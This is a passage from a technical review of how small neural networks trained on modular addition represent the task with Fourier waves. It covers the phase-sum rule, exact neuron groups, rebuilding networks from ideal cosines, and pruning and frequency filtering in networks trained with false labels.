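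The number of frequencies a network uses is a poor guide to its performance when the modulus changes. Kam and colleagues found that networks with about 20 effective frequencies had a test loss of 0.00019 at p = 41 and 0.488 at p = 113. Only 20 frequencies exist at p = 41, so the networks there use all of them, while those at p = 113 use about a third of the available frequencies and also have fewer neurons.

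The spread of frequencies is less even when p is not prime. At p = 66, McCracken and colleagues found that networks more often learn frequencies that share a factor with p. A wave with k = 11, for instance, repeats every six positions. They also found neurons with a second, weaker frequency, mostly in narrow networks. In very wide networks, a few neurons learned waves with a half-integer frequency. These waves do not repeat after p steps, so the construction does not include them.

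## Do trained phases obey the sum rule, and are they random?

Trained neurons obey the phase-sum rule to within a few degrees in most networks where researchers have measured it, though networks with the tanh activation are an exception. How the phases vary from neuron to neuron depends on training. Some networks have phases spread evenly around the circle, while others have small groups of neurons whose noise waves cancel almost exactly.

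The two properties are separate. The sum rule keeps the signal wave intact, and the spread of phases across neurons determines how well the noise waves cancel.

### How closely neurons follow the rule

To test the rule, researchers take the DFT of a neuron's three lists, read off the phases at the dominant frequency and compute

δ = φ_a + φ_b − φ_c.

Under the rule, δ is zero. If the three lists were unrelated, δ would be equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle. Errors multiply the signal by the average of cos δ, so small ones weaken it only slightly. Normally distributed errors weaken it by 1.5% if their standard deviation is 10°, and by 13% if it is 30°.

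Gromov plotted histograms of δ for trained networks and found a strong peak at zero after both plain gradient descent and AdamW. The peak was sharper with AdamW, so those networks came closer to the construction.

Swaroop tested the rule in ReLU networks with the circular correlation, a correlation coefficient for angles. It is 1 when two angles always move together and near 0 when they are unrelated. For the structured neurons of 15 networks, the circular correlation between φ_a + φ_b and φ_c was 0.9986. If the phases are evenly spread, this corresponds to a typical error of two or three degrees, depending on which standard definition of the coefficient applies. It would be just as high if every output phase were off by the same angle, but the points in Swaroop's scatter plot lie along the line φ_c = φ_a + φ_b, which rules this out.

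This figure leaves out the unstructured neurons, which follow the rule less closely. Switching them off changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average.

The rule also holds in networks that fail at the task. In Swaroop's experiments with wrong training labels, the correlation for structured neurons was at least 0.996 at every noise level, including 30%, where the networks failed on nearly all unseen sums.

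For the quadratic activation, Swaroop's three networks averaged 0.940 with dead neurons included and more than 0.999 without them. Dead neurons have input weights so small that their phases carry little information.

He and colleagues use a shared input list, for which the rule is φ_c = 2φ, where φ is the input phase. They plotted 2φ against φ_c for the trained neurons, and the points lie on the line φ_c = 2φ.

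### Why tanh neurons can be half a turn off

The scatter plot for Swaroop's three tanh networks shows two clear lines. One is the sum rule, φ_c = φ_a + φ_b, and the other is half a turn away, φ_c = φ_a + φ_b + 180°. Because of the second line, the circular correlation was only 0.048. It rose to 0.9674 when Swaroop ignored differences of half a turn.

Swaroop left the cause to later work, but a symmetry of tanh can account for the second line. Tanh is an odd function, meaning tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so flipping the signs of all of a neuron's input and output weights, and of any input bias, leaves its contribution to every score unchanged. Flipping the sign of a cosine shifts its phase by 180°, so φ_a + φ_b shifts by 360°, which has no effect, while φ_c shifts by 180°.

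Every tanh neuron that obeys the rule thus has an equivalent version that misses it by 180°. Random starting weights make neither version more likely, so training should produce both about equally often. The two lines then cancel in the correlation, leaving it near zero.

A squaring neuron doesn't have this problem, because flipping the sign of its input weights leaves its output unchanged. The flip adds 180° to both φ_a and φ_b and leaves φ_c the same. The two shifts total 360°, so the sum rule still holds.

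### How training lines up the phases

He and colleagues derived equations for the early stage of training with the quadratic activation, when all weights are small and the network trains on the full table. They follow one frequency in one neuron. With M_in and M_out for the amplitudes of the input and output waves, and δ = 2φ − φ_c, the equations are

dM_in/dt = 2p · M_in · M_out · cos δ

dM_out/dt = p · M_in² · cos δ

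dδ/dt = −p · (4·M_out + M_in²/M_out) · sin δ.

(He and colleagues print a minus sign inside the last bracket, but their separate equations for the two phases give a plus.)

Under the third equation, δ moves towards zero from either side. If the phases start more than 90° out of line, cos δ is negative, so both waves shrink at first, then grow once the misalignment falls below 90°. Only a neuron that starts exactly 180° out of line stays misaligned, and its waves keep shrinking.

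Under these equations, M_in² · M_out · sin δ stays constant, so a wave can grow only if its misalignment shrinks. Suppose the two amplitudes start equal and δ starts at 90°. Then δ falls to about 4° by the time the output amplitude has doubled, and to about 0.03° by the time it has grown tenfold.

This may explain why structured neurons obey the rule even in networks that never solve the task, since any wave that has grown a lot from small starting weights must have aligned. The errors of two or three degrees in Swaroop's networks are larger than the equations predict, but the equations don't cover ReLU or training on 30% of the table, both of which apply to those networks.

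### Uniform phases need not be independent

The same equations predict random phases across neurons, at least early in training. While the weights are small, each neuron develops independently of the others, so phases that start independent remain so. He et al. prove that, in the infinite-width limit, input phases that start uniformly distributed also end up uniform, and each output phase ends up at twice its input phase.

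He and colleagues' trained ReLU network fits this prediction. For one frequency group, they averaged the cosines and sines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ over the neurons, and all eight averages were close to zero.

This shows that the phases are spread evenly, but not that they are independent. The phases 0°, 60°, 120°, 180°, 240° and 300° are perfectly even, yet any five determine the sixth. Groups in this network contain 47 phases on average. If 47 phases were independent, each of the eight averages would typically be about 0.1, while exactly balanced phases would make the averages for 2φ and 4φ zero. He and colleagues call the phases independent and uniform, but averages "close to zero" are consistent with either independent or exactly balanced phases.

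A histogram of all the phases in a network also can't distinguish random phases from balanced groups, because balanced groups with different rotations can look random when pooled.

This may be why Gromov describes trained phases as approximately random in one place and as not independent in another. Gromov argues against independence on the grounds that trained networks need fewer neurons than constructed ones with random phases. Unequal amplitudes could partly explain that difference, but Gromov did not test them separately.

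### Four or six neurons per frequency

Tian compared trained networks with exact solutions one frequency at a time. The networks had 512 neurons and the quadratic activation. Tian trained them on 90% of the table for p = 23, 71 and 127, using squared error and the Adam optimiser for 10,000 epochs. The runs for this comparison used a weight decay of 0.00005.

In all of these runs, each frequency ended up with four or six active neurons. Around 95% of these groups matched one of Tian's exact constructions. The mismatch averaged less than 0.3% of the solution's size for groups of four and was up to about 5% for groups of six.

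To find a match, Tian searched for ways to split each group into two smaller sets. For example, a group of four can come from these two pairs:

- (φ_a, φ_b) = (0°, 0°) and (90°, 270°)
- (φ_a, φ_b) = (0°, 0°) and (0°, 270°)

Adding each entry of the first pair to each entry of the second gives four neurons:

| Neuron | φ_a | φ_b | φ_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 2 | 90° | 270° | 0° |
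| 3 | 0° | 270° | 270° |
| 4 | 90° | 180° | 270° |

All four obey the sum rule, and their output phases take only two values, a quarter turn apart. Independent random phases would almost never form this pattern. The group cancels every noise wave except cos C, which the rest of the network can remove. Groups of six combine a pair with a set of three in the same way.

Larger moduli have a higher share of groups of four:

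| Modulus p | Groups of four | Groups of six | Other | Active neurons out of 512 | Neurons in the exact solution of width 2p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 47% | 51% | 2% | about 56 | 46 |
| 71 | 73% | 25% | 2% | about 159 | 142 |
| 127 | 83% | 16% | 1% | about 273 | 254 |

The percentages cover the groups that Tian's search could split, and the counts of active neurons follow from them. At every modulus, the trained networks use only slightly more neurons than the exact solution that combines one group of six with groups of four. At p = 127, the trained networks average about 1.4 of the six-neuron groups that remove the leftover cos C waves, while the exact solution needs one.

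In a smaller example with p = 7 and 20 neurons, training left six active neurons at each of the three frequencies. That makes 18 in total, as many as in the exact network built by hand for the same modulus.

Weight decay helps explain why the groups are so small. Tian proves that a path of zero loss connects a larger exact solution to a smaller one when the larger is the product of the smaller and another factor. Weight decay can therefore shrink the network along this path without making its answers worse. In the experiments, stronger weight decay shifted the groups towards smaller sizes, until it became so strong that all the weights fell to zero.

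Exact solutions leave some angles free, but training doesn't set these at random. Tian found that their distribution was far from uniform and favoured symmetric arrangements. Some exact solutions that the theory allows never appeared.

### Why the same width gives different phases

Tian's networks for p = 23 and the main network of He and colleagues have the same modulus and the same width. Both start with about 47 neurons for each available frequency, but they end up very different:

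| | He and colleagues | Tian, p = 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | ReLU | square |
| Loss | cross-entropy | squared error |
| Input lists | shared by a and b | separate |
| Training pairs | all | 90% |
| Active neurons per frequency | about 47 | 4 or 6 |
| Phases within a frequency | close to uniform | nearly exact cancellation |

The choice of loss may explain much of the difference. With 47 neurons per frequency, random phases give a wide enough margin to make the cross-entropy tiny, so adjusting them further would barely lower the loss. Squared error, however, penalises any leftover noise. Assuming a peak of height 1, random phases at p = 127 and 512 neurons would leave a squared error of about 1, which is as bad as outputting zero for every candidate.

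The stage of training matters too. Neurons develop independently only while the network's output is small. Once the output is large enough to change the errors, each neuron's gradient depends on the other neurons' outputs, and training can adjust their phases jointly. Nobody has changed the loss alone while keeping the rest of the set-up fixed, so the other differences in the table could also contribute.

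### What the critical width shows

At p = 47, Kam and colleagues found that their networks passed 90% accuracy at a critical width of 30.9 neurons, a sixth of what the eight-neuron solution needs. They take this difference as a sign that the unwanted waves cancel only partly across neurons.

The width alone doesn't show this, because a network can leave out most frequencies. 31 neurons are enough for five balanced groups of six, which would get every sum right.

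The accuracy is better evidence. At the critical width, the networks still got about a tenth of the unseen sums wrong, whereas a network of exactly balanced groups would get them all right. So either some noise remains or the weights differ from the construction in some other way.

The frequency measurements of Kam and colleagues also speak against five balanced groups. At p = 47 and width 32, the network's power was spread over the equivalent of 16 frequencies, which leaves an average of two neurons for each. If each neuron carries one frequency, at most three of those 16 frequencies could have six neurons. Dividing the width by the effective number of frequencies gives an upper limit on the average group size:

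| Modulus p | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 11.6 |
| 47 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 113 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The smallest exact solution that covers several frequencies needs slightly more than four neurons per frequency. At p = 47, Kam and colleagues report perfect accuracy on unseen sums with 64 neurons, an average of at most 3.3 per frequency, so that network does not need to cancel its noise exactly at every frequency.

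Still, trained networks do better than networks with random phases would. Under the normal approximation for the noise, a constructed network with random phases and p = 47 should get about 70% of sums right with 31 neurons. It would need roughly 50 neurons to reach 90%, while the trained networks need 31. This places the trained networks between random phases and exact cancellation, which agrees with Gromov's comparison of widths. Better phases are the obvious explanation, though training can also adjust amplitudes and frequencies.

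Tian's results are therefore compatible with those of Kam and colleagues. Tian's networks have at least eight neurons per available frequency, enough to form exact groups at every frequency. At the critical width for p = 47, the average is only 1.3 neurons per available frequency.

### A dissenting footnote

Mohamadi and colleagues write in a footnote that Gromov takes the analytical solution to be the one gradient descent finds, but that "this did not seem to be the case in our experience." The footnote gives no measurements and does not specify which part of the solution was missing.

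If they mean that trained phases are not independent random draws, they agree with what Gromov says about trained networks. Tian's small, nearly exact groups also support this reading. The eight-neuron solution of Mohamadi and colleagues, which they describe as inspired by Gromov's, doesn't use random phases either.

If they mean that trained neurons lack single waves or don't obey the sum rule, several experiments with the same activation contradict that. Gromov's histograms peak at zero even after plain gradient descent. In Swaroop's networks with the quadratic activation, structured neurons that are still in use follow the rule almost perfectly. The four-neuron groups that make up most of Tian's solutions at larger moduli consist of single waves that obey the rule exactly.

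However, none of these later experiments repeats the training method of Mohamadi and colleagues, who used plain gradient descent with a small penalty on the network's largest weight. Ordinary weight decay shrinks all weights. In their classification experiments, Mohamadi and colleagues also divided each step by the size of the gradient and trained on 2p^(5/3) pairs, which is about 44% of the table at p = 97.

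A penalty on the largest weight could flatten the tops of the waves, because the main component of a square wave is 27% larger than a cosine with the same maximum. It is unclear whether the penalty was strong enough to do this, since its coefficient was only 10⁻⁴ in one set of experiments and 10⁻²⁰ in the other. Measuring the spectra and phases of networks trained with this penalty would show which part of Gromov's solution, if any, they lack.

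The disagreement doesn't affect Mohamadi and colleagues' grokking theorem, which requires that an exact solution with small weights exists but doesn't depend on which phases gradient descent finds.

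## Does a trained network still work when its weights are replaced by ideal waves?

Trained networks still work with most activations when ideal waves replace their weights. Swaroop rebuilt ReLU networks using only the frequencies and phases of their trained neurons, and the rebuilt networks got 99.96% of unseen sums right. Networks that had failed because of false training labels also solved the task once rebuilt this way.

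Tests like this are needed because a match between weights and a formula doesn't show what the network's answers depend on. In the networks that Swaroop trained with 30% false labels, the structured neurons have matching frequencies and obey the sum rule, yet the networks fail on nearly all unseen sums. A network whose weights closely match clean waves could also get its answers from the small remainder that the waves leave out. Researchers can test whether the waves are enough by replacing the weights with ideal waves, and whether the network needs them by removing them.

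### Rebuilding a network from its frequencies and phases

Swaroop's procedure treats each neuron separately:

1. Take the DFT of the first input list and find the frequency with the largest amplitude.
2. Read one phase for each of the three lists from their DFTs.
3. Discard all the weights and write three new lists at that frequency, with those phases and amplitude 1.
4. Set the bias to zero. (These networks have biases, unlike Gromov's.)

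For 256 neurons and p = 97, replacing the weights with ideal waves reduces 74,496 weights to 256 frequencies and 768 phases. The output phase comes from the trained weights, not from the sum rule, so without further training the rebuilt network can work only if the trained phases roughly obey the rule.

Swaroop tried both cosines and square waves for the input lists, with cosines for the output list. The table gives the accuracy on withheld sums, averaged over 15 seeds:

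| False training labels | Trained network | Rebuilt with cosines | Rebuilt with square input waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.9992 |
| 10% | 0.5518 | 0.9937 | 0.9945 |
| 20% | 0.0523 | 0.9815 | 0.9847 |
| 30% | 0.0040 | 0.9432 | 0.9582 |

Without false labels, replacing every weight with a cosine adds about one mistake across the roughly 6,600 withheld sums. With 30% false labels, the trained network scores below the 1.03% expected from guessing, but the network rebuilt from cosines gets about 95% right.

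Square waves score slightly better at high noise, but this is weak evidence about the shape of the trained weights, because square input waves also beat cosines in ReLU networks with random phases, where there are no trained weights to match.

### What the ideal waves contribute

The procedure removes all the other frequencies, gives every neuron the same amplitude and deletes the biases. Some of the accuracy could therefore come from the clean waves rather than from anything the network learned.

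As a control, Swaroop applied the procedure to random weights and got an accuracy of about 1/97, the same as guessing. The three phases of a random neuron are unrelated, so the signal waves cancel across neurons. The control shows that the procedure doesn't supply the answer itself, but it doesn't show how much the procedure amplifies weak structure already in the weights.

The constructed networks with random phases are a more demanding comparison because they also have ideal waves and satisfy the sum rule exactly. With ReLU and cosines, they reach only 97.9% accuracy at 256 neurons. The networks rebuilt from clean training make about a fiftieth as many errors, and the random-phase networks need more than 384 neurons to match them. Swaroop also reports near-perfect accuracy for rebuilt networks at every width from 96 neurons up, whereas random-phase networks reach 58.5% at 96 neurons.

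Trained phases must therefore cancel the noise waves better than independent random phases do. Gromov proposed this to explain why trained networks can be narrower than constructed ones, but unequal amplitudes could also have explained the difference. The rebuilt networks rule out that alternative, at least for ReLU, because all their amplitudes are 1. The choice of frequencies is also an unlikely cause, because Swaroop got the same results with random frequencies as with evenly assigned ones.

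Swaroop then repeated the procedure with the learned amplitudes, offsets and biases put back. With cosines, the accuracy was 99.97% without false labels and 93.6% with 30% false labels, almost the same as before. The improvement in the noisy networks must therefore come mainly from removing the other frequencies, not from making the amplitudes equal. The biases hardly matter in the clean ReLU networks, where the effective bias of every structured neuron is below 0.06 and a typical wave has amplitude 0.45.

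These results concern accuracy, which depends only on which score is highest. The learned amplitudes and the discarded weights could still affect how far the correct answer's score exceeds the others, and Swaroop does not report the loss of the rebuilt networks.

### Before the network generalises

Swaroop also rebuilt networks from weights saved at the point of memorisation, when training accuracy first reached 99%:

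| False training labels | Trained network | Cosines, amplitude 1 | Square input waves, amplitude 1 | Square input waves, learned amplitudes and biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0000 | 0.810 | 0.852 | 0.552 |
| 10% | 0.0001 | 0.791 | 0.840 | 0.610 |
| 20% | 0.0004 | 0.723 | 0.780 | 0.570 |
| 30% | 0.0010 | 0.614 | 0.676 | 0.465 |

This is surprising because the spectra have no clear peaks at this stage, and in most neurons the strongest frequencies of the three lists don't match. The procedure discards about nine tenths of a list's power and gives all three lists the frequency of the first.

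The phases at that frequency must already partly satisfy the sum rule. A ReLU network with random phases that satisfy the rule exactly needs about 150 neurons to reach 81%. The rebuilt network has 256, so imperfect alignment reduces its signal by roughly a quarter. This is consistent with the equations for early training, in which a wave's phases align while the wave is still small.

Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that the network already encodes while it is memorising. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that the weights contain enough information to build a good solution but the trained network's output barely uses it. Ideal waves also contribute more at this stage than at the end of training, since restoring the learned amplitudes and biases lowers the accuracy from 85% to 55%. The amplitudes are still uneven at this stage, and the biases are larger.

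In networks trained with 30% false labels, the cosine solution in the weights kept improving, but the networks' outputs did not reflect it. With their weights replaced by ideal cosines, the networks' accuracy rose from 61% at memorisation to 94% at the end of training, while the accuracy of the trained networks stayed below chance.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* offers a reason why false labels do so little damage to the waves. If uniformly random labels replace a share α of the training labels, the average force that builds the waves is multiplied by 1 − α while the weights are small. With 30% false labels, the average force would still be 70% of its usual strength. The false labels also add random errors to the force, but these average to zero. Like the growth equations from the same work, this result doesn't cover ReLU. In an experiment with GELU and 10% false labels, the growth of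 the neurons with the cleanest spectra came almost entirely from the correctly labelled examples.

For the quadratic activation, networks rebuilt with ideal waves at memorisation already reach 100% accuracy. This test is less demanding because 256 squaring neurons with random phases also reach 100% and can tolerate considerable misalignment.

### Removing neurons

Doshi and colleagues removed neurons instead of replacing their weights. They used their network that had memorised its false labels (35% of the training labels were random) and still solved almost all the unseen sums. It had 500 neurons with the quadratic activation and trained on half of the table for p = 97. They ranked the neurons by IPR and deleted them one at a time, in two separate runs:

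| Order of removal | False training labels | Correct training labels | Unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest IPR first | accuracy falls steadily | stays high | stays high |
| Highest IPR first | stays high | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |

General damage from losing neurons can't explain this pattern, because each order of removal destroys one ability and spares the other. The second run also shows that the network got its correctly labelled examples right with the same neurons that solve the unseen sums, rather than by simply memorising them.

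In the first run, overall training accuracy settled at about 65%, the share of training labels that were correct. In experiments by Doshi and colleagues, strong enough weight decay produced the same result during training. The network ignored the false labels and gave the true sums for those examples, and low-IPR neurons almost disappeared. With even stronger weight decay, the network learned to add, then lost the ability as all its weights shrank towards zero.

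Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each neuron's output, leaves the low-IPR neurons in place but learns to give them less weight than the high-IPR neurons. This has much the same effect as deleting the low-IPR neurons.

Pruning can show which neurons matter but not which part of their weights matters, because each remaining neuron keeps all its weights, including any components outside its strongest frequency. The experiment therefore shows that the network depends on its periodic neurons, but it doesn't show that the cosines in their weights would be enough on their own.

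### Removing frequencies

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* makes this distinction by filtering each neuron's weights. The filter finds the strongest frequency in a neuron's output list and keeps only that frequency in all three lists. Unlike Swaroop's procedure, it leaves the learned amplitudes and phases unchanged.

The networks used ReLU, had up to 4,097 neurons and trained on half of the addition table for p = 113. Even when 80% of the training labels were false, the filtered version of a wide network got almost all unseen sums right. A second version, made from the discarded frequencies, still reproduced many of the false labels but did poorly on unseen sums. The filter also made networks with the quadratic activation more accurate, and generally did the same for networks trained on correct labels.

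The outputs of the two versions do not add up to the original network's output, because the activation is nonlinear. If the activation is the square, for example, a neuron whose summed input is x + r, where x comes from the main wave and r from the rest, outputs x² + 2xr + r². The filtered version computes x² and the remainder computes r², so neither includes the mixed term 2xr. The experiment therefore can't divide the original network's answers exactly between the waves and the remainder.

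Filtering improved accuracy far more than removing whole neurons. To choose which neurons to remove, the experimenters ranked them by IPR and kept the group that scored best on a separate validation set. Ranking neurons by the largest contribution each could make to the output gave similar results. Filtering the neurons chosen by this second ranking helped further, but accuracy was still well below that from filtering the whole network, so the discarded neurons must contain useful waves.

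This complicates Doshi and colleagues' division of neurons into two separate groups, which they inferred from a pruning experiment. In their experiment, with 35% of labels false, deleting the low-IPR neurons left a network that solved the task. Under heavier noise, a single neuron can carry part of the rule at one frequency and part of the memorised noise at others. The studies also differ in loss function, modulus and main activation, and neither varies these one at a time, so they don't show why learning the rule and memorising the noise separate so cleanly in Doshi and colleagues' network.

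Filtering also partly works in a transformer. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output weights lowered accuracy on false labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised accuracy on unseen sums from 76.8% to 87.8%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training sums fell only slightly, to 98.1%.

Removing any frequencies might hurt accuracy, so a filter needs a control too. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ran one on networks trained on addition modulo 31, which has 15 non-zero frequencies. It ranked the frequencies by their power in the input weights and compared the strongest with random selections of the same size. Keeping the strongest preserved more accuracy than keeping random ones, and removing the strongest reduced accuracy more. This held for every selection size from 2 to 14, in every seed and for both learning rules.

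*K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) gives independent evidence that networks trained on false labels contain usable structure. The experimenters took the features a network had learned with 16% false labels and used them in a recursive feature machine, a learning method that is not a neural network. The machine reached almost perfect accuracy at every noise level tested and did better than the network. Features from a network trained with 32% false labels worked less well, so heavy noise does degrade them.

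### Swapping the activation

He and colleagues left the weights alone and changed the activation. As seen earlier, their ReLU network still gets every sum right with even powers but fails with odd ones. The full results add the loss and two functions that, like ReLU, are neither even nor odd:

| Activation at test time | Part that is the same for x and −x | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (original) | half the absolute value | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.000 |
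| Absolute value | all of it | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| x² | all of it | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| x⁴ | all of it | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.000 |
| x⁸ | all of it | 0.051 | 1.000 |
| log(1 + e²ˣ) | log(eˣ + e⁻ˣ) | 0.0012 | 1.000 |
| eˣ | (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2 | 0.00065 | 1.000 |
| x | none | 4.246 | 0.041 |
| x³ | none | 3.891 | 0.036 |

Any function can be split into an even part, which is the same for x and −x, and an odd part, which changes sign. Only the even part can produce the wave cos(A + B), because shifting both input waves by half a turn flips the sign of cos A + cos B, and so of any odd function of it, but leaves cos(A + B) unchanged.

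With x or x³, which have no even part, the loss is higher than 3.14, the loss from giving all 23 candidates equal scores.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* extends this to networks trained on false labels by replacing ReLU with its mirror image, which turns positive numbers into 0 and reverses the sign of negative ones. The mirror image has the same even part as ReLU and the opposite odd part. After the replacement, accuracy on unseen sums stayed the same or improved, while accuracy on the false labels fell. The rule therefore works through the even part, whereas the memorised labels depend at least partly on the odd part. Replacing ReLU with the square function, which has no odd part, had a similar effect.

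The same symmetry can explain the one clear failure of Swaroop's replacement test. Trained tanh networks got 99.6% of unseen sums right, but the rebuilt versions got only 0.8%. Tanh is an odd function, so with pure cosines and no bias it can't produce the signal wave, whatever the phases. With a non-zero bias it can, because tanh(x + b) has an even part. The trained networks probably rely on biases, or on constant offsets in their input lists, and the procedure deletes both. (If the rebuilt versions used ReLU instead of tanh, they would fail because some neurons miss the sum rule by half a turn and cancel the signal from the others.) Swaroop did not investigate the cause. Rebuilding the tanh networks with their biases intact would test this explanation.

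Swapping the activation is a weaker test of the cosine construction than replacing the weights, because it leaves all the learned weights in place and so doesn't show whether the main waves alone are enough. The accuracies were also measured on sums the network had trained on.

Swaroop, Doshi and colleagues, and He and colleagues all used networks trained with AdamW in their replacement, pruning and swap experiments. Gromov found that networks trained with plain gradient descent have phases that follow the sum rule less closely. None of the AdamW experiments shows how well such a network would work after its weights were replaced.
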